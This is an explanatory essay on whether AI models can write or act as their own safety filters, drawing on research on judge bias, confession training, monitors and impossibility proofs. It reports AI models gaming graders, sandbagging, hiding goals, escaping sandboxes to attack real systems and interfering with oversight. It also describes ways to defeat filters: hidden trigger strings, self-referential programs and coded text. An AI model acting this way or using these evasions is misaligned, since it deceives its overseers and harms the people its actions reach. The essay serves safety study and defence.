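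Suppose the developer uses stored examples to set a threshold, approving any patch rated above 6. If the model rates its own broken patches two points higher than the stored ones, broken patches that should have received a 5 or 6 will be approved, and she could not have seen this in the stored test.

### Preferring one's own text

Self-attribution bias is different from self-preference, which researchers had already found in models that compare texts. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above text by people or other models when human readers consider them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

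Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that the models simply like familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity would be 4. Models rated low-perplexity texts higher than human readers did, whoever had written them. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model.

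Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model can correctly prefer its own answer to a weak model's every time. Khullar's experiments avoid this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only its position.

The two biases also need different remedies. Moving an action to a new conversation should remove most of the self-attribution bias, but probably not self-preference, because the text will be just as familiar to another copy of the model. Using a different model as the judge may reduce self-preference, though Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that models also favour text from related models. Self-attribution bias is probably the bigger problem for a filter that judges one action at a time. Self-preference could matter more during the filter's design, for example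 if a model has to choose between its own draft of the rules and a person's.

### Rewarding a model for owning up

Developers can also train a model to report its own misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, researchers asked it for a "confession", in which it listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted anything it was unsure about.

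A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences to fool the grader, although the counts were wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

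The grader for the confession can also make mistakes, so the model might learn to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly will usually be easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task grader, so training favours the trick. If a false denial also fools the confession grader half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as that grader accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, since the model can show exactly how it cheated.

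OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak grader for both a model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted nearly all its failures to comply.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all responses, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to more than 95% of its misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in half of its responses, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour, and if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, 22%.

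OpenAI found that most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about lying, but the coverage argument still holds, because a model can't confess to a fault it doesn't know about. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer the report's questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

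In most of the tests in their follow-up, further training made the model more likely to connect its bad behaviour to an instruction it had broken. It seemed to do worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In many of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against releasing models that scored too well.

A reader's reply on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, argues that if a model reports that everything is fine, checking the report may take as much work as checking the original answer. Being able to verify confessions easily therefore doesn't help when a model falsely denies doing anything wrong.

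Confessions also come from the same conversation as the answer, where Khullar and colleagues found models most lenient. Barak and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because the model can still use the activations from when it wrote the answer, while a fresh copy would have only the text. They hadn't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. Training might overcome the leniency, but nobody seems to have compared a trained confessor with a separate monitor on the same actions.

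OpenAI's confessions also cannot stop an action that has already happened, so an operator who wanted to use them in a filter would have to ask for one before the action took effect.

### Admitting a hidden goal

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used much simpler training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when others were far cheaper, and told it not to reveal the goal.

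When asked directly about a hidden goal, the original model always denied having one, for an F1 score of 0. After the training, its score was 0.98, and it falsely admitted to a hidden goal at most 1% of the time. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well, partly because an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful.

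The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the secret goal, or make that easier for an outside monitor to catch. The goal was also in the model's standing instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could still read. Noticing a bad habit left by training would be much harder.

*Off-policy honesty training generalizes better* reports that training a model to admit to supplied wrong answers, which it would never have given, worked better than training it to admit to its own errors. If that is right, the training may teach a general willingness to admit mistakes more than any skill at finding them.

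Training a model to be honest could make it worse at its main job. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small add-on that is switched off during the model's ordinary work.

### Honesty that the reward ignores

A model that admits its failures may stop doing so after more training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using small open models and an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The main model, with 1.5 billion weights, had already learned to say when it failed. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and ran the same procedure 20 times.

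The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, ten runs started from the same half-trained model and differed only in later random choices, yet they admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. The rate ranged from 19% to 85% even when the same training data was split into different batch sizes, which changed only how the computer rounded its arithmetic. Some models instead claimed success, and these false claims made up between 9% and 28% of the main model's failures.

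So even if a new version of a model solves problems as well as the previous one, an operator can't assume that it still reports its failures as the previous one did. The staleness argument applies here too, and the problem is especially hard to notice because the usual tests of ability would show little change.

Explicit training seems to help. Feng and colleagues also taught models to begin with "Thanks for the question." When the models had no rule for when to use the phrase, its frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after further training. Penalising a model for drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed puzzles also made its admissions more consistent, but the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. Both results support rewarding honest reports directly,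 as OpenAI did, rather than relying on them to persist through training for something else.

### Giving the judge less of the story

Some coding tools already separate the agent from its reviewer. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends reviewing code in a new conversation, because Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". It also warns that a reviewer told to find problems will usually report some, even when the code is sound.

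Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate classifier to decide which commands to approve. The classifier, which at first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It doesn't see the agent's tool output either, because a web page or file might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic tried including both and got worse results.

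OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat a request for approval as another obstacle. A separate agent therefore decides whether commands can run outside a restricted environment. This reviewing agent denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had gone too far. The developers caution that it can still be misled and that it is never shown actions inside the restricted environment.

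Automatic approval can be imperfect and still catch more dangerous commands than a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. People protecting their own code might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the share they blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

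Reviewing code in a separate conversation doesn't remove errors that the writer and reviewer share. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer built from the same underlying model as Codex, the agent that writes the code. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on people's work. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code, especially when it had little time for reasoning. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but Codex's bugs may also be harder to find. OpenAI takes the similar rates of useful comments as a sign that the reviewer still works, and monitors whether the gap widens.

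A developer who wants to know how often a monitor fails should test it on actions from the agent it will guard, in the format it will use. If the agent and monitor share a model, that means testing the monitor on that model's own outputs. Software tests can label code, but people will have to label many other actions.

Such examples are scarce. Anthropic had 52 real cases of Claude going beyond what a user had authorised, and auto mode's classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, though these were a different kind of action. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The 52 cases include only actions that a user refused or that someone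 flagged afterwards, so they don't show how well the classifier catches actions that nobody noticed.

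## Is a perfect filter possible, whoever designs it?

All the filters tested so far make mistakes, and better training data would prevent some of them. But for certain policies, no filter can avoid both misses and false alarms, whoever designs it. Amer, Kinczel and Long work out which policies these are in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November 2026 preprint.

Here, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and every other text is permitted. A filter is a program that receives a prompt and the model's output, and always finishes by either blocking or passing the output. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm, given any text, always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it.

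The theorem applies to a model that can produce every finite string of characters, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a model, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, a programmer can use that algorithm as the filter. For the other half, suppose that someone has a perfect filter. She can then decide whether the policy forbids any given text:

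1. She runs the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another, in a fixed order, until it produces the text. The search must end, because the model can produce every text.
2. She gives the filter the text and the prompt that produced it.
3. The filter is perfect, so its verdict on the text is correct.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, there can't be a perfect filter either.

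Any filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it perfect, which is impossible for such a policy. So a filter that completely avoids one kind of mistake, either misses or false alarms, must make infinitely many of the other.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it also covers filters that are language models. Letting the filter make random choices doesn't help, because there is still some output that it gets wrong at least half the time.

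### Which policies are undecidable?

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can scan the text for them, but a policy about truth may be undecidable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements of arithmetic without including false ones, so no filter can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. An algorithm can decide whether statements are true if they involve only addition.

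Policies about what a program does are usually undecidable too. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. Someone could write a program that first runs another program, P, and deletes the files only if P stops. A filter that always judged such programs correctly would also determine whether P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every P.

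Running a program can reveal that it is harmful, if it eventually does something harmful. But if it has done nothing harmful after a week, it might be harmless or just slow.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that their results follow from this older work. Their main addition is an exact boundary between the policies a filter can enforce perfectly and those it can't. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for systems that check AI agents. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

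### A program that runs its own filter

A more direct argument uses a program that refers to itself. Suppose that a filter reads programs and is supposed to block exactly those that would delete a user's files. Someone writes a program that does the following:

1. It gets a copy of its own text.
2. It runs the filter on that text.
3. If the verdict is "pass", it deletes the files. If the verdict is "block", it stops without doing anything.

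The filter is wrong about this program either way. Passing it is a miss, because the program then deletes the files, and blocking it is a false alarm, because the program would then have done nothing.

The first step is possible on an ordinary computer, where a program can read the file it is stored in or contain instructions for reconstructing its own text.

The filter can't avoid this problem by running the program to see what happens, because the program would run the filter, which would run the program again, and neither would finish. Adding an exception for this program fixes only that case, because someone can write a new program that runs the corrected filter.

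The argument shows that every such filter makes at least one mistake, but the mistake might not matter much in practice. An attacker would need a copy of the filter, or some way to run it, to exploit the mistake. An operator could also protect the files by denying the program permission to delete them.

### "Will your next answer be no?"

Self-reference also limits what a model can predict about itself. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to the question "Will your next answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer wasn't no. If it answers no, it is also wrong because the correct answer was yes.

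Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves a general version of this. He considers any device that takes a question and gives an answer *Y*, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. To predict itself completely, the device would need to answer correctly when asked whether its own answer will be no. The correct answer to that question is always the opposite of the one it gives, so the device would need

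*Y* = −*Y*,

which is impossible when *Y* is 1 or −1.

More computing power doesn't remove the limit, because Wolpert traces it in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) to the device being part of the world it is meant to predict. A team of devices has the same limit, since the team as a whole is another device and has its own question that it can't answer.

A different device might be able to answer the question that the first one can't, but two independent devices can't both predict each other completely. Suppose Alice must say whether Bob will answer yes, and Bob must say whether Alice will answer no. Alice is right only if they give the same answer, and Bob is right only if they give opposite answers, so they can't both be right. An operator can therefore avoid the first model's limit by using a second model to predict the first, but the second model has its own limits.

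These results rule out complete self-prediction, but they don't show that many questions are unanswerable, or that the unanswerable ones matter to a filter's designer. In *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, Syrakos makes a similar point about a puzzle in which a prediction changes what it predicts. He thinks the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to prove the prediction wrong.

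The contradiction arises because the answer determines the fact in question. In tests like Gondil's, a model predicts whether it will refuse a request in a separate conversation that doesn't include the prediction. The contradiction doesn't arise there, so useful self-prediction remains possible.

The problem could return if the target model sees the forecast. A model that did the opposite of whatever was forecast would make every forecast it saw wrong, including its own. A designer who uses self-predictions should therefore avoid showing them to the model that is about to act.

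### Filters that would take too long

A filter can also exist in principle but take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that run much faster than the models they guard. They prove that if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle is secure, then for some models no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

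The puzzle, called a time-lock puzzle, is quick to create but slow to solve, because solving it takes many steps that must be done in sequence. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 after each squaring. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Because 60 is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, so she can subtract multiples of 60 from the exponent. That leaves

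2¹⁰²⁴ → 2⁴ = 16.

A real puzzle uses a number so large that nobody is known to be able to factor it in a reasonable time. Anyone who doesn't know the two factors has to do all the squaring.

In the proof, a puzzle conceals a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The target model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. Other versions of the proof apply to slower filters, but in those the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

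Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can also fail, even though they check the model's finished output, and even when they run for longer than the model. In their construction, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones. They give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. The result doesn't prevent a filter from catching harm that is easy to recognise in the text, as it often is with instructions for a weapon.

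The researchers admit that the models in these proofs are artificial, but say contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter is secure against everyone, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models behave like the ones in the proofs.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. The theorems rule out a guarantee that works for every possible model, but they don't show that an outside filter must fail for any particular commercial model.

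A filter that reads the target model's activations might avoid the problem with prompts. It wouldn't have to solve the puzzle, because the model would already have solved it, and some trace of the solution might appear in the activations. The theorem doesn't cover filters that read activations, but nobody has shown that a probe would find the trace.

An operator could also use a filter as powerful as the target model, such as another copy of it. Ball and colleagues object that people would then need a way to make the filter itself safe. If they could do that, they might as well use the filter in place of the model.

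### Text that depends on its reader

Both kinds of filter mentioned above are meant to classify text by its meaning, which can depend on who reads it. "The weather is lovely" is harmless to most people, but two people could agree beforehand that it means "start the attack".

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) turn this into a proof in *LLM Censorship*. They assume that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it, that the model can write in any code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

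For any permitted text and any forbidden one, there is a code that turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, and the user may know it. A perfect filter therefore has to treat the permitted text as forbidden. Since this applies to every permitted text, the filter must block everything unless the policy forbids nothing.

Unlike the results about programs, this result applies even when the length of the output is limited. But its assumptions are hard to meet. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, although tools for running programs help. The user also has to choose a code without knowing what the model would have written. Often the user has to explain the code in the conversation, where a filter that reads the question and answer together may find it. The proof is most worrying for codes that the filter cannot learn about.

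A filter could also judge each answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm, because a user could ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components also appear in legitimate software.

They recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, by limiting access and monitoring users, instead of expecting a classifier to solve it. An operator could also restrict a model to a list of approved answers, but this would make the model much less useful.

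### What remains possible

None of these theorems sets a minimum for a filter's average error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy, there is a filter with no misses and a false-alarm rate as low as anyone likes. Suppose the texts on some finite list make up 99.9% of a model's outputs. A filter could pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. It would have no misses and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. This isn't a practical design, because the list would be enormous and somebody would have to sort every text on it correctly. But it shows that a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate.

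A low average doesn't protect against attackers, who look for the mistakes. If α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of success, and λ is the smallest loss that a success causes, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in a million is an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed and cause $1 billion of damage each, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic.

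The theorem about undecidable policies also doesn't apply when outputs have a maximum length. There are then finitely many possible outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would make a perfect filter. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* also finds that exact answers are possible for finite models. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of exactly 100 tokens, far too many to list. A shorter description of the same filter might exist, but for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right filter for every maximum length.

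For agents, perfect enforcement is sometimes practical. A monitor can wait until a program tries to delete a file and then stop it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will. This also works on the self-referential program. If the filter passes the program, the monitor stops the deletion, and if the filter blocks it, the program doesn't try to delete anything.

Here Amer and colleagues require a precise list of harmful actions and a monitor that sees every action and can stop it in time. The rule can also cover a sequence of actions, if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence breaks it. A daily limit on an agent's total transfers is one such rule.

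The difficulty returns when the harm is in the content. Sending an email is an ordinary action, and a monitor that has to decide whether the email is deceptive faces the same problem as any other filter. But if the email persuades another agent to make a payment, a monitor on that agent could still stop the payment.

### Does it matter who writes the filter?

These limits apply to any filter, whoever designs it. A filter that a person designs is also a program, so the same theorems cover it. A model can't design a perfect filter for itself under an undecidable policy, but neither can a person, so this is no reason to give the job to a person. The limits on speed also apply to every author. A very capable one may write a better fast filter, but that filter still can't solve a puzzle that takes longer than the filter is allowed to run.

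The theorems do count against letting a model approve its own filters without limit. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine for every filter whether it misses any of them. Imagine a filter that passes a text exactly when program P finishes within as many steps as the text has characters. If P never finishes, the filter blocks everything and so misses nothing. If P does finish, the filter passes every text above a certain length, including forbidden ones. Checking the filter therefore requires knowing whether P finishes. The result holds even for a policy as simple as banning one word.

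*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to prove a similar result about AI systems that rewrite themselves. No procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement. This undermines claims of automatic certification, but it doesn't favour human judgement, because people have no general procedure either. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular filter works.

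An author can make such proofs easier by choosing simple rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers rules for agents that use tools. If the rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine in general whether a rule will ever block anything. A more restricted language avoids this problem and can still include counters that only go up, such as total spending, if the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. An operator could require a model to write its rules in such a language, then use ordinary software to check whether each rule can ever take effect.

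A model that writes its own filter may have the filter's exact text, which the self-referential program needs to defeat it. An operator can try to hide a human-written filter from the model, but hiding one the model wrote is harder. This is a problem mainly if the model might try to get around the filter, and it is less serious when a monitor can stop the harmful action directly.

For an undecidable policy, someone also has to choose which mistakes to accept. Amer and colleagues want policies to state the tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the attackers it assumes. They warn that extra blocking isn't automatically safe, because it might stop a warning or remedy that somebody needs. A model can estimate how many harmless answers a stricter filter would block, but the mathematics doesn't determine how many are worth losing to stop one harmful answer.

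## What checks would a filter written by an AI system need?

A model that knew all its own faults could still write a bad filter for itself. It might be careless, or its training might have taught it to chase test scores, as when Anthropic's research agents reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. It might also weaken the filter on purpose, and self-knowledge would then make things worse because the model would know which rule to leave out.

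An AI system could sabotage a filter without making it look weak. It could add a reasonable-sounding exception to the policy, mislabel a few hundred training examples, or write tests that deliberately leave out the cases the filter misses.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors about this kind of risk in the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the statement says misaligned models could undermine safety research and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that flaws passed on to future models would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

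Companies have to tell investors what might go wrong, so the warning alone doesn't show that a model has sabotaged safety work. But according to IBTimes UK, the statement also reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to grade or oversee them.

An operator can test the filter instead of trusting the AI system that wrote it, but this works only for the cases the tests cover.

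### How much a clean test proves

If a filter blocks all of *n* harmful texts, the operator can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, she needs to test 30,000 harmful texts without a miss. If the filter misses one, she needs about 47,000 in total.

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the filter will face in use. Large test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If the 30,000 texts are 100 paraphrases each of 300 requests, and the filter treats all paraphrases of a request alike, the operator has only 300 independent trials. She can then claim only that the miss rate is below 1%.

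A random test can miss rare cases. If one in 100,000 harmful texts is in a language the filter can't read, a random sample of 30,000 harmful texts will include none in that language about 74% of the time. The filter could then get a perfect score even if it would miss every harmful text in that language.

Attackers cause more trouble because they don't pick their texts at random. If a filter misses 1 in 10,000 harmful texts, an attacker who tried 10,000 at random would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers do better by refining the attempts that came closest to succeeding.

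A dishonest AI system could write a filter that passes random testing but has a deliberate hole. For example, the filter could work correctly except that it lets through any text containing a certain string of 12 letters. There are about 10¹⁷ such strings, so random tests would almost certainly miss the right one, but the system could use it at any time. If the filter consists of written rules or ordinary code, a person might spot the exception by reading it. In a trained classifier, the exception would be hidden in the weights. The operator could train the classifier herself and have the system supply only the examples, but mislabelled examples could teach the classifier the same exception.

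Honest authors can also pass by luck if they get enough attempts. A filter with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of missing none of 30,000 texts. If a model submits 20 such filters and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one misses nothing is about 64%. The operator therefore has to limit the number of submissions or write a new test for the filter she picks.

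### What Anthropic's audits missed

Somebody also has to think of the right test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. It had disclosed three of them in July, and its first search had missed the fourth. The company admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

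The models had been told, incorrectly, that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. It has since added one to its tests, and says that other gaps probably remain.

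Anthropic checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyber misuse would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5, given the same tool outputs without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This fits the evidence of self-attribution bias and suggests that reviewers should examine a model's filter before reading the model's explanation of why it is sound.

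Audits of models had seemed more reliable in the spring. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's conclusion in April that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had no "unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents don't refute the April conclusion, since they didn't involve Mythos Preview.

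A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety in its draft prospectus. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic isn't sure how they would behave on the real internet.

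Checks matter most for a filter against the model's own misbehaviour. To test such a filter, the operator needs examples of the misbehaviour, and a model that behaves well in tests won't produce them. A guard model might also recognise test items, so the operator should mix them into ordinary traffic.

### When two filters miss the same things

A filter that shares the model's blind spots might miss 5% of harmful outputs in a general test but 60% of the harmful outputs the model itself produces. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's outputs is harmful, the filter would let through about 1 harmful output in every 1,700 outputs, rather than the 1 in 20,000 expected from the test.

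The general test can't show which miss rate applies, because its texts didn't come from the model itself. About 20 harmful outputs from the model would be enough to tell, since the filter would miss about 1 at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. But to collect 20, a person or model without the same blind spot has to review about 20,000 outputs.

Multiplying two filters' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their mistakes are unrelated, which operators often assume when they add a second filter. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this assumption on 560 agent actions that a filter should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 59 actions, and they had 29 misses in common, compared with about 6 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 75 actions but had only 7 misses in common with one of the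 judges, close to the 8 or so expected by chance.

Yang converts such overlaps into a number of independent filters. If *P* is the share of actions that all the filters miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the combination is worth

ln *P* / ln *g*

independent filters. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. The rules and one judge were worth about 2.1.

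A judge from another company did little better as a partner than one from the same company. How a filter works seems to have mattered more than which company made it, since the rules match patterns in the text while every judge interprets the action. But the rules missed 46 of 87 actions in a separate set, which mostly involved cloud systems they weren't written for. Yang also didn't test the filters against attackers who adapt to them, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

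The way a test counts its results can also make a filter look better than it is. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of the actions if sending an action to a person for review counted as a catch, but 9.8% if it didn't. A model that designs both a filter and its test could choose the more favorable measure without technically cheating.

Other studies have found that language models from many companies share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,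 found the same trend with a different measure. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions where models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

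These are exam questions that measure which wrong answer the models chose, so they don't show how often two safety filters miss the same item. Combining models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote of three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. An operator has to measure the benefit for the filters she plans to combine.

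Checking whether two filters miss the same attacks gets harder as the filters improve, because there are fewer misses to compare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a guard model that blocked 96% of the attacked prompts on one target, leaving too few misses to show whether other safeguards failed on the same prompts.

### How OpenAI checks its own models

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and extended its monitoring.

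NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's expanded system. Probes first check a model's activations for signs of trouble, and a second model reviews the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the second model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. Human responders handle cases that may need intervention. For the most advanced training runs and for internal use of its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the second model.

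OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have passed. An operator could do the same with any filter written by a model to estimate how much the filter misses. If reviewers find 3 real problems in the 5%, there are probably about 60 in all, though the margin of error is wide with such a small count. The estimate covers only problems that the reviewers can recognise.

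To test the system, OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The system's builders already knew about that attack, so the replay wasn't a held-out test. A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

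According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, without relying on each project having its own off switch.

OpenAI uses models to attack its safeguards as well as to run them. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, it reports that its strongest models tried to break out of the systems that contain models during training and found several weaknesses. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI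 calls this an aspiration for now.

### Who should do which job?

An operator can let a model design some parts of a filter and not others, since the case for using a model is different for each part.

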